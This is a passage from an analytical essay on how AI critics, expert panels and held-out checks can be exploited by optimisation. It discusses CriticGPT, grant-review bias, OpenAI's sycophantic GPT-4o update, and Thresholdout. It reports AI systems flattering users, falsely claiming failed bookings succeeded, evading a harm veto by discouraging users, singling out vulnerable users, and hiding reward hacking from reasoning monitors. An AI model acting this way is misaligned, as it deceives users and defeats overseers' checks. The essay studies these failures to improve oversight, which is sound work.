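| Critiques that missed no serious problem | Fewest | More | About as many as CriticGPT alone |
| Invented flaws and nitpicks | Far fewer than CriticGPT | Most | In between |
| Preferred to a critique by a person alone | – | 62.8% | 60.4% |

The two preference rates each have a standard error of more than two points, so raters showed no clear preference between the critic and the team. Adding a person mainly removed false claims. Contractors often deleted the critic's comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own. CriticGPT invented fewer flaws than ordinary ChatGPT did when asked for a critique, but McAleese and colleagues say it still invented them at quite a high rate.

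Raters preferred the models' critiques to those written by people more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, compared with 63% on bugs ChatGPT had made itself. This may be partly because people found the planted bugs harder to catch. CriticGPT had also trained mostly on planted bugs and had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among them.

The team also ran a version of CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had called flawless. Most of these answers did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly low rating.

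These two figures describe different sets of answers, since the 24% covers only those in which the critic had reported a problem. If the critic had flagged a quarter of all the answers, including every one that a second reader would have marked down anyway, the result would also have been 24%. The comparison therefore shows that the critic is useful for choosing which answers to recheck, but it does not show how much a critique improves a person's judgment of a given answer. Some people may also have lowered their ratings because of a convincing false alarm.

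### A search that learns what the critic misses

None of these tests trained a new code-writing model on the verdicts of people who had read critiques. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but they note that critics could also introduce consistent new biases into people's verdicts.

A test with planted bugs measures how many faults people catch in a fixed collection of programs, but a search changes the collection because it builds on the programs people approve. Suppose 95% of faulty programs have an ordinary fault, which people with a critic catch 99% of the time, and 5% have an unusual fault, which they catch only 10% of the time. About 83% of the faulty programs they approve then have the unusual fault, and so do about 83% of the faulty programs in the next generation.

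| Faulty programs | With the unusual fault | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 5% | 95% |
| After one round of selection | 83% | 26% |
| After two rounds | 99.8% | 10% |

The critic looks excellent on the original collection and is almost useless two rounds later, although neither the critic nor the people have changed. This calculation leaves out correct programs, which people also approve. If a search can find those easily, they will make up most of the results, and the faulty ones won't matter much. Critique assistance may even encourage this by making programs with ordinary faults less likely to be approved. The danger is greatest when correct programs are hard to find and a fault that everyone misses is easy to produce.

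McAleese and colleagues tested critiques on problems of this harder kind, taken from programming competitions, which the model solved only after many attempts. Contractors saw a correct solution paired with a failed one and had 20 minutes to tell which was which without running the code. Critiques did not help significantly. The team suspects this was because it spent far more computing on finding the solutions than on the critiques, which came from an early critic that wrote only one per solution. The failed solutions had not been selected for human approval, and such selection could make the task harder still.

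The contractors who planted bugs during training adapted somewhat to the critic. When they had to check that a critic sometimes missed their bugs, they planted noticeably subtler ones, which both the researchers and the critics found harder to spot. If a contractor can do this in a few attempts, a search that makes thousands could probably produce flaws that are even harder to spot.

One possible defense is a second check with different weaknesses. The team trained models to judge whether a program contained a planted bug, without explaining why. Critics still found the bug about 54% of the time in the tenth of cases where the best of these models was most confidently wrong. A search would have to get past both checks, though it could still do so if they missed some of the same faults.

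### Better critics, and the people who read them

In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) say that current language models often merely repeat a solution's reasoning when they check it. To address this, the researchers trained a critic to examine each step of a mathematical solution a second time from another angle. The critic found more errors and helped another model correct its work, but the researchers did not test whether it helped people judge solutions.

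King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that, on every measure they could construct, AI reviews of academic articles were better than reviews by well-paid human experts. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, has already added an AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. But a better review does not guarantee that the person who reads it will reach a better verdict.

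Experiments with evaluators show that the form of the help matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked an AI's factual claims with help from another AI. The assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging AI output with AI help, concludes that it is hard to help judges who know that the AI is usually, but not always, right.

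OpenAI has since put a successor to CriticGPT into everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that can read a whole software project and run its code. Because programmers soon ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms, the team accepted that it would miss some bugs. A comment is worth making if this number is positive:

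P(correct) · (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) · (cost of a false alarm).

If catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10 and a false alarm wastes another 20, the reviewer should comment only when the comment is at least 37.5% likely to be right. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This figure only roughly measures accuracy, since a programmer can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one.

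The code-writing model and the reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, so the writer could learn to produce faults that the reviewer misses. Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean way to measure this directly, so they compare how programmers respond to the reviewer's comments. Programmers acted on 46% of its comments on code written entirely by the model and 53% of those on human code. The team considers the reviewer similarly effective on both. The gap could be an early sign that the model's faults are harder to detect, but it could also come from differences in the code or in how much its authors care about it.

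OpenAI trains the code-writing model with separate automated checks, partly because using one checker for both purposes could teach the model to write in an overly cautious or stylized way. The model therefore does not learn directly from people who have read the critiques. No published experiment seems to have trained a generator on such people's verdicts and then tested whether it learned to get flawed work past them. We therefore have evidence that critiques help people find faults, but not that they still help when a search is optimizing for those people's approval.

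### How lower scores changed grant reviewers' minds

Critiques could also make people reject good new ideas. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment in which reviewers saw scores rather than critiques. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (*Conservatism Gets Funded?*, 2021) ran it with a US medical school in two real funding competitions, one for computational approaches to health problems and one for research on microbes in the human body. In total, 369 evaluators judged 97 proposals, and the school awarded more than $250,000.

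Each evaluator read a proposal and gave it an overall score, from 1 to 8 in the first competition and from 1 to 9 in the second. The screen then showed a range of scores, such as 2–5, that supposedly came from other reviewers. The researchers had invented these scores and chose at random whether to show high or low ones, although in the first competition they randomized this only for evaluators whose first score was in the middle of the scale. Evaluators could then change their original score.

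| Change in score, relative to evaluators who saw scores similar to their own | After lower scores | After higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| All first scores | −0.76 | +0.45 |
| Middle first scores only | −0.63 | +0.56 |

Lower scores changed evaluators' minds more than higher ones did, which Lane and colleagues call a negativity bias. The second row is the fairer comparison, because some evaluators with very high or very low first scores could only be shown scores on one side of their own. The gap there is 0.06 points, about half its standard error by a rough calculation from the published figures. It grows to 0.16 when the analysis adjusts for the exact first score, and to 0.40 when it also compares different reviews by the same person. All these estimates show a larger effect for lower scores, but the bias may be much smaller than the first row suggests.

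The evaluators in the second competition also explained their decisions. Those who had seen lower scores wrote about the merits of the proposal in 84.6% of their comments, compared with 73.9% after higher scores and 61.7% after similar ones. One evaluator lowered a proposal's score from 5 to 3 after seeing scores of 1–3, explaining that the applicants had not said how they would control for an important influence on gut bacteria. The scores the evaluator saw were invented, but they had prompted the evaluator to look for weaknesses.

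These weaknesses may have been real. The experiment didn't track how the projects turned out or how risky they were, so we don't know whether the lower scores were more accurate. If a search had produced the proposals, a second look prompted by low scores might have exposed some empty ones. But evaluators apparently didn't try as hard to find overlooked strengths after seeing high scores, which is a concern for novelty.

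Such changes can decide which proposals get funded. In 160 evaluations, the invented range happened to match the other reviewers' real average. Evaluators lowered their score in 40 of these cases and raised it in 14. If funding had depended on these evaluations alone, four of the ten top-ranked proposals in the first competition and two of the five in the second would have lost it.

### A list with only faults

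The claim that critiques would push people in the same direction is an inference from this experiment. An evaluator who sees a low score learns that others were unimpressed but not why, and so may look for faults of any kind. A critique names particular faults, which the evaluator can check and dismiss. It could therefore have a weaker effect than a low score, or a stronger one if its arguments are convincing.

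A list of weaknesses can put novel work at a disadvantage even when evaluators have no negativity bias. Suppose a conventional proposal has strengths worth 4 points and weaknesses worth 1, while a novel proposal has strengths worth 8 and weaknesses worth 4.

| What the evaluator counts | Conventional | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| All strengths and all weaknesses | 3 | 4 |
| All of both, but weaknesses count 1.7 times as much | 2.3 | 1.2 |
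| Half of the strengths and half of the weaknesses | 1.5 | 2 |
| Half of the strengths and all of the weaknesses | 1 | 0 |

The factor of 1.7 is the ratio of the two effects for all first scores in the grant experiment. With the ratio of 1.1 for middle scores, the novel proposal would still win. The last two rows assume that the evaluator weighs strengths and weaknesses equally. Without help, the evaluator notices half of each and correctly prefers the novel proposal. A complete and accurate list of faults reverses that choice, because it reveals the remaining weaknesses but none of the strengths the evaluator missed. Invented faults would make the problem worse, especially if a critic trained on familiar work mistakes an unusual feature for an error.

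Jacqueline Lane, who led the grant study, later worked on an experiment that comes closer to a direct test. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) had 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screen 48 real entries to a competition for ideas that would make health care fairer. Some worked alone, some saw whether GPT-4 recommended passing or rejecting an entry, and some also saw its reasons. People with AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those who worked alone, whether or not they saw reasons. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on grounds that called for personal judgment, people followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons. Reasons made no significant difference when the grounds were factual.

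More rejections are not necessarily worse, since some entries deserved rejection. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the experiment, reports that both groups with AI advice did better than people working alone, but adding reasons to the advice brought no further improvement. There were also signs that the reasons led people to reject more high-potential, unconventional entries.

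A newer version of the paper, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), is more critical. Recommendations alone improved people's decisions, but recommendations with reasons did not. Reasons made people more likely to follow wrong advice to reject an entry, because they relied on the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves. The advice counted as wrong if a panel of experts would have let the entry through. Experts tend to mark down novel proposals even without a critique, so this measure could miss some good new ideas that people rejected.

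GPT-4 gave a recommendation along with its reasons, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a list of flaws. But it shows that written criticism from a model can lead people to reject ideas that experts would keep.

A small increase in rejections can matter a lot when ideas build on one another. If each of the ten or so published ancestors of a typical Picbreeder image had faced an extra 9% risk of rejection, only 39% of such lineages would have survived. The real loss would be smaller because some users would have reached similar images by other routes, but a list of faults is especially likely to get stepping stones rejected.

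Sharing one critique can also remove the disagreement that lets unusual candidates survive selection. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small test in which four people rated a conference submission using the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, working without the critique, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The average fell only from 5.75 to 5.25, but the highest score fell from 8 to 6. An any-one rule that required a score of 8 would therefore have kept the paper under the original reviewers and dropped it under the others. With one paper and eight people, this may be chance, but it is what one would expect if everyone reads the same list of flaws.

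### Critiques that might spare unusual work

The most direct remedy is a critique that lists strengths as well as faults. In the example above, an evaluator who saw every strength and every fault would again prefer the novel proposal. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a post on a technology firm's blog, the researchers who ran the screening experiment suggest testing this. Evidence on similar designs is mixed and does not involve new ideas. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who could compare the evidence for different answers wrongly dismissed the AI's help less often than people who saw only an explanation. But *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that this kind of help did not improve people's decisions, even compared with no AI help.

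Listing strengths also gives the search a new way to exploit people. A model can easily write a persuasive account of why an idea is original, and the reviewers in the Stanford study overrated the novelty of a model's proposals even without such an account. If the search also learns which candidates the critic praises most warmly, that praise becomes another way for candidates to appeal to evaluators. A safer list would include only strengths that an evaluator can verify, such as a test that the new design passes and older ones fail.

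Critics could also confine themselves to faults that people can check. An evaluator can test "This program fails when the list is empty" in a minute, but has to take "the contribution seems limited" mostly on trust. In the screening experiment, giving reasons increased the AI's influence on matters of judgment, but not on matters of fact. People who clicked more on the AI's factual objections also overrode them more often, especially when the AI had given reasons, which suggests that some of them were checking. Jain and colleagues' finding that people place their trust better when given only the evidence than when given an AI's explanation also supports this approach.

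This restriction should spare many unusual ideas from vague objections and would limit the harm from invented faults. But a search could still exploit people wherever faults are hard to check, for example with a research proposal that sounds deeper than it is. The restriction may also favor candidates whose faults are hard to state precisely. It therefore suits code better than early research ideas.

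Evaluators could also record a rating before they see the critique. This preserves their independent opinion, including the occasional 8 from someone who sees promise in a strange idea. The critique can still influence them afterward, since reviewers in the grant experiment changed their scores even though they had already recorded them. Evaluators would also have to rate each candidate twice, and the first rating has no protection against the tricks that the critique is supposed to expose.

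A search could use the first rating to decide which candidates stay in the archive, and the second to decide which ones get money or serve as parents for the next round. To keep strange candidates from going unused, it could reserve a few places among the parents for those whose rating fell sharply even though the evaluator confirmed none of the listed flaws.

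## Expert testers against user approval: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A held-out check is a judgment by people whose opinions the search doesn't learn from. If the evaluators steering a search love a candidate but these outsiders have doubts about it, the search may have exploited the evaluators. In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers had such doubts about an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the company released it anyway.

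The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the incident describes sycophancy much like evaluator exploitation, as answers that "exploit quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable" without being better. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the more detailed of the company's two accounts, reports that the model also endorsed users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

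### A reward for thumbs-up

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, among other things. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also used fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

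Changes that pass separate tests can do harm in combination. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each shift 20% of the weight toward users' approval would therefore both look harmless alone, but training with both would favor flattery.

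OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29), attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, an approach similar to the hindsight ratings in the shopping experiment. But this may not reduce sycophancy, because users who enjoy flattery may still enjoy it months later.

### What OpenAI knew before the launch

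| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts | Some worried about tone and style, and some said the behavior "felt" slightly off |
| Automated test for sycophancy | None |

The experts were experienced model designers who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, a practice OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". They did not name sycophancy as the problem, although the company had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI also had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet made their work part of its launch tests.

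OpenAI then had to decide whether a few testers' subjective impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It launched the update because the users in the trial had responded well, and it later said this was "the wrong call".

The trial was poor evidence on this question. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also been trained on, as well as preferences between pairs of answers and how much people used the model. As on the voting sites, testing with new people could show that a high score was due to chance, but not that it depended on a weakness they shared with earlier users.

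Success in such a trial can even be a slight reason for suspicion. Suppose that one update in ten exploits its users, that the trial goes well for 90% of exploitative updates and 60% of sound ones, and that testers have doubts about 50% of exploitative updates and 10% of sound ones. A good trial then raises the probability of exploitation from 10% to 14%, because exploitative updates are more likely to please people. If the testers also have doubts, the probability rises to 45%. At those odds, another week of testing would have been a small delay compared with the risk to the 500 million people who used the product every week.

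The result depends heavily on how often testers object to sound updates. If they had doubts about half of those too, their doubts would not be evidence of a problem, and the probability would stay at 14%. OpenAI doesn't report how many earlier updates seemed slightly off to someone but turned out fine. We know about these doubts because the launch failed, which makes the testers look more perceptive than they may have seemed at the time.

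The testers' description of the model as "slightly off" also didn't identify a specific fault to check. OpenAI could have collected the conversations that bothered the testers and sent the same messages to the old and new models. People who had used neither could then have judged which model contradicted users who were wrong. This would have produced a test for sycophancy within a few days.

### Withdrawal and new rules

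The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed how it approves launches. It had mostly used safety tests to block models that could help a malicious user do direct harm. It had used tests for made-up facts and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. It promised to treat made-up facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an extra phase in which volunteers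 would try some models early and give direct feedback.

Some later evidence suggests that the models became less sycophantic. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early measurements on real conversations, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward while training GPT-5, so a good result is weaker evidence than it would be if the model had never trained on anything similar.

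These figures also describe the model, not the launch rules. To judge the rules, we would need to know how often testers had doubts about later updates, whether OpenAI delayed those updates, and whether the doubts turned out to be justified.

### A veto inside the loop

A check inside the loop affects what the search learns, whereas OpenAI's testers only gave an opinion on the finished product. Such a check can stop the search from producing bad candidates, not just keep them from being released. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with simulated users months before the GPT-4o update.

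A language model played the users and rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. The conversations in the top sixteenth counted as thumbs-up and those in the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The chatbot, Llama-3-8B, was trained on both groups, then talked to more users and was trained again, until its ratings stopped rising. It behaved well on most tasks at first but learned harmful behavior within a few rounds.

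To prevent this, Williams and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto the harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried four versions. One used a simple question about harm, one used a list of principles, and one used a five-point scale with a strict limit. The last also trained the chatbot to avoid whatever the veto rejected. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

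| Task | Harm learned from approval alone | With a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about personal problems | Encouraging drug use, theft or violence | The veto caught most overt cases, but the chatbot could still learn the harm from borderline ones |
| Political questions | Agreeing with extreme views | Same |
| Advice on risky behavior | Leaving out the negative consequences | The veto missed much of the subtle persuasion |
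| Booking tickets | Claiming that failed bookings had succeeded | The false claims stopped, but the chatbot steered users away from booking |

In the booking task, the booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see. Users rated the chatbot badly if it admitted the error, so it learned to claim success. Once the veto removed those lies, the chatbot learned to ask questions such as whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather. A user who then gave up the trip would never find out that the booking had failed. The veto model often missed this subtler behavior, even though Williams and colleagues had shown it the error and told it that hiding errors was deception.

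This can happen even if the chatbot has no information about the veto. For example, out of 100 conversations, the chatbot might lie in ten, discourage the user from booking in ten and admit the error in 80. Users rate lies highest, discouragement next and honesty lowest. If the veto removes 95% of the lies and 10% of the discouragement, an average of 0.5 lies, 9 cases of discouragement and 80 honest conversations remain. The top-rated sixteenth of these is between five and six conversations, and about nine tenths of them are cases of discouragement, so the search now selects mostly for the trick that the veto is worst at catching.

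Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data helped even less. The harmful behavior fell only slightly even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. But the chatbot did better on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which made the remaining harm harder to notice.

Those tests were outside the loop, but they still missed the problem because they didn't include the situations in which the chatbot misbehaved. In one experiment, only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful advice on personal problems. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and treated almost everyone else properly. When the descriptions differed only in the user's favorite color, it learned to give harmful advice to people who liked red. A random sample of 50 conversations with such a chatbot has a 64% chance of including at least one with a vulnerable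 user. But an expert who always talks to it as a confident professional could hold thousands of conversations without seeing the harm, so testers need to play people unlike themselves.

The experiment shows what can happen, but not how often in real products. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice task, simulated users who did something risky always had a good experience afterward. GPT-4o-mini also made most of the harm measurements, so the results may leave out harm that it tends to miss. Williams and colleagues found similar behavior in larger models with up to 27 billion parameters, but didn't test with real users.

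Google's safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model describes a similar effect in a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. According to the passage Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of it in the solutions increased by 26%, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

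### How a held-out check wears out

A check outside the loop avoids this problem only as long as its verdicts don't influence later models. If a panel rejects a model and the developers change it and resubmit it, the panel has become part of a slow training loop. The GPT-4o testers probably had little influence of this kind, since the update was one of only five major ones in about a year. Their check failed because OpenAI overruled it. If a company submitted candidates every day, the same panel's verdicts could become unreliable within a few months.

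Luck alone is enough to cause trouble. Suppose experts wrongly pass 5% of exploitative candidates. The chance that they pass at least one of n independent submissions is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

With a second panel whose errors are independent of the first panel's, only 0.25% of exploitative candidates get past both.

| Exploitative candidates submitted | At least one passes one panel | At least one passes two independent panels |
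|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 12% |
| 100 | 99% | 22% |

If both panels have the same blind spots, the last column will look more like the one before it.

Developers won't necessarily release an exploitative candidate, because sound ones can pass too. If 90% of candidates are exploitative, and experts pass 5% of those and 80% of the sound ones, 36% of the candidates that pass are exploitative. If a more aggressive search makes 99% of candidates exploitative, that share rises to 86%. The experts are equally accurate in both cases, but a candidate they pass deserves much less trust in the second.

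Learning from the verdicts speeds this up. With a constant 5% error rate, an exploitative candidate has better than even odds of getting through by the 14th submission. If the developers learn enough from each rejection to raise the next candidate's chance of passing by a fifth (from 5% to 6%, then 7.2%, and so on), they need only eight submissions. This can happen without the developers intending it, if they fix whatever the panel complained about and keep whatever it overlooked.

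### Noise and a budget

Statisticians have the same problem when they repeatedly test ideas on the same data. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates it with a cartoon in which scientists test whether jelly beans cause acne. If they test enough colors of jelly bean, one will eventually appear linked to acne at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers try to prevent such mistakes by setting aside a holdout, which is data they use only to check their final result. But they often change their analysis after seeing the result and check it on the holdout again, so the analysis gradually fits chance patterns in the holdout too.

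Hardt was part of the team behind a remedy, which appeared in *The Reusable Holdout*, an article in the journal *Science*, and in a more technical paper by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Their method, Thresholdout, places a program between the analysts and the holdout:

1. The analysts propose something to measure, such as the share of cases that a new model gets right.
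2. The program calculates it on both the training data and the holdout.
3. If the results differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 plus some random noise, the program returns the training result, which the analysts could have calculated themselves.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout result with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

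If a model gets 81% of the training cases and 80.5% of the holdout cases right, the program will probably return 81%. If another model gets 90% and 80%, the program may return 80.7%, and a budget of ten falls to nine. The analysts learn that the second model has overfitted, but the noise hides the influence of any single holdout case, so they can't adapt their next model to the peculiarities of those cases.

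The number of questions that the method can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the analysts overfit only a limited number of times. The holdout does have to be large, however. One of the conditions that Dwork and colleagues prove sufficient for its size n is

n ≥ max(2B / (ν·τ), ln(6/p) / τ²),

where B is the budget, ν the scale of the noise, τ the largest acceptable error and p the chance of exceeding it. With a budget of 10, noise of 0.02, an acceptable error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the holdout needs 10,000 cases. Such guarantees are cautious, and fewer cases may be enough in practice.

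### From data to people

People label the cases in a holdout once, and a computer can then test any number of new models on them. But each candidate chatbot writes new answers, so a panel of experts has to read them again for every candidate. At ten minutes per answer, 10,000 verdicts would take almost 1,700 hours, so few panels could come close to the formal guarantee.

The threshold needs adjusting too. Thresholdout uses up its budget whenever the training data and the holdout disagree, which should be rare if the analysts work carefully. Users and experts disagree all the time, partly because they want different things, so their disagreements would exhaust the budget quickly. An organizer could instead look for gaps between user and expert ratings that are larger than usual. If users normally rate a company's models 0.10 higher than experts do, a gap of 0.12 can be ignored, but a gap of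 0.25 should be investigated.

A more basic difference is that Thresholdout only keeps the result on the holdout close to the result on the whole population from which the cases came. Applied to a panel of twelve experts, it would keep a search from exploiting the peculiarities of those twelve, but not a weakness that all such experts share. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, the trained model misled readers more often than the original did, even though those readers had taken no part in its training.

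Unlike a stored dataset, human testers also change over time. Testers who talk to one flattering model after another may stop noticing the flattery, and a panel whose members discuss their impressions can settle on a common opinion. As with the restaurant inspectors, new testers would help, as long as they rate candidates before hearing the others' opinions.

The principle of revealing little carries over better than the formula. Dwork and colleagues also prove that if the earlier answers can take at most 2ᵏ different forms, as with k yes-or-no verdicts, the chance of error on the next test is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be on a fresh one. For a panel that is wrong 5% of the time, this limit reaches 80% after four verdicts and exceeds 100% after five, so it no longer guarantees anything. Scores from 1 to 10 reveal more, so the limit exceeds 100% after only two. This is the worst case,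 in which developers make perfect use of every verdict, and most will learn far less. But the calculation shows why a panel becomes unreliable sooner if it gives detailed comments than if it gives only a pass or fail.

Developers need detailed comments to improve a model, but one panel can't both provide those comments and judge releases well for long. A company could let some experts explain every fault they find and treat them as part of the development loop. A separate panel would see only the few candidates ready for release and answer yes or no. After an agreed number of rejections, the company would recruit new members for that panel. It would also have to decide in advance what to do if the panel rejects a model that users love, since OpenAI faced that question while already preparing a launch.

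### Doubts about something unfamiliar

The GPT-4o incident provides very little evidence about novelty. OpenAI was adjusting the personality of an existing product, and its testers were judging whether the model behaved well, not whether it had produced anything new. Novelty wasn't a goal for the simulated users of Williams and colleagues either.

A good but unfamiliar design could also feel slightly off to an expert, as the GPT-4o update did to its testers. For a chatbot, wrongly blocking an update does little harm, because people can keep using the previous version while the company investigates. In a search for new ideas, a discarded candidate may have been a stepping stone to better ones. Until it is clear how well experts recognize real novelty, their doubts should delay a candidate's release but not remove it from the archive.

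## Can experts recognize real novelty? Plagiarism searches and grant review

An expert check protects novelty only if the experts reject ideas that merely look new and accept those that are new. The best evidence on false novelty comes from a study in which experts searched for the hidden sources of AI-written research proposals, and the best evidence on real novelty comes from a medical grant competition that randomly assigned evaluators to proposals.

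### An hour spent looking for the source

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, had 13 experts examine 50 research documents written by language models. Thirty-six were new proposals, three on each of 12 topics, from the Stanford program whose ideas reviewers had rated as more novel than people's. The other 14 were examples that earlier projects had published. The experts were told to presume that each document was copied and to look for its source. They then scored the overlap from 1 (completely novel) to 5 (the method matched an existing one step by step). A 4 meant that the document had borrowed significantly from earlier work.

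The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents (36%) a 4 or 5, and only two a 1. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the suspected sources to check, and they confirmed 12 cases (24%). None of these documents credited the work they had borrowed from.

The instruction matters because an ordinary reviewer assumes good faith and mostly asks whether an idea seems new. The answer depends on what the reviewer remembers, so a model can easily pass by renaming a method and giving it a new motivation. A reviewer who expects to find a source has to search for it and compare the two methods in detail. This often took over an hour per document, about twice as long as the Stanford reviewers spent on a whole review. Gupta had first tried this kind of search on ten of the published examples and found substantial overlap with existing work in six, which experts in the earlier studies had missed.

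Gupta and Pruthi compare this to looking for bugs in a program. People find more bugs if they assume some exist, and others can then confirm them. The comparison is only partly right, because a bug makes a program fail, whereas overlap between two methods is a matter of degree. An expert told to find a source can probably find some resemblance to almost anything.

### How much the experts overstated

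The paper's peer reviewers raised this objection, and the scores give it some support. When the source papers' authors checked the experts' judgments, they lowered the score by one point in 33% of cases and by two or more in 22%. These authors might have been expected to exaggerate, since they stood to gain credit for the idea, but they often lowered the scores, so the 12 cases that survived are fairly convincing. However, nobody rechecked the documents that the experts had cleared, and most documents had only one expert reader. Gupta and Pruthi therefore regard 24% as a lower bound.

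A more serious gap is that the experts didn't examine any proposals by people. In response, Gupta and Pruthi used a language model to look for complaints about copying in old peer reviews of human papers. It found them for about 3% of 990 papers, with rates at the four conferences ranging from 0.8% to 6.3%. This is a poor substitute for a control group, because those reviewers weren't told to look for copying. If experts miss most copying unless they search for it, as Gupta and Pruthi argue, they will have missed it in human papers too. The study shows that much of the AI-written research was less new than it looked, but not how much worse the models were than people.

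The sample also limits the result. The Stanford program wrote 40 of the 50 documents. Experts chose which three of five proposals to examine, so they may have picked ones that seemed familiar. The 13 experts include Gupta, and the 50 documents include the ten trial examples. Even if all six suspicious trial examples were verified, the 40 non-trial documents contained at least six verified cases, or 15%.

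### Automatic checks and the cost of rejecting too much

An hour of expert time per candidate is too much for a search that produces thousands. Gupta and Pruthi tested whether software could detect plagiarism instead. They had a model write 480 proposals, each a disguised copy of one existing paper, and gave them to two language models, along with the literature search system OpenScholar and the plagiarism checker Turnitin. None reliably detected the copying unless it was told which paper to compare. Finding the source was harder than recognizing the match.

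Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested automatic checks on both kinds of error. To test for false novelty, they disguised each of 95 recent papers in four ways, from a simple change of voice to a complete restructuring, and ran each check against a list of about 20 papers that included the source. They also repeated the test without the source on the list, so that the same disguised version should count as new.

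To find examples of real novelty, they generated 3,000 ideas from 30 papers and had a model compare them with later publications. They kept 400 ideas that each had at least one contribution researchers published afterward and none found in the earlier papers.

| Novelty check | Disguised copies rejected (of 380) | Rejected with the source removed | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
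| Filter from the Stanford program | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| AI Scientist, first version | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 4% |
| ClaimNov, by Liu and colleagues | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |
| Word-matching filter from AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0% |

The Stanford filter rejects nearly everything, so it looks perfect in the first column. Anyone who tested it only on copies would think it was the best check available.

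ClaimNov divides a proposal into two or three claims, finds the most similar claims in earlier papers, and rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one. A language model then uses all the ratings to classify the whole proposal as new or not. When Liu and colleagues instead rejected any proposal with even one central claim that seemed to be covered, they caught all 380 copies but also rejected 57% of the later-published ideas. Most good research contains something old, so finding one familiar part doesn't show that the whole proposal is a copy.

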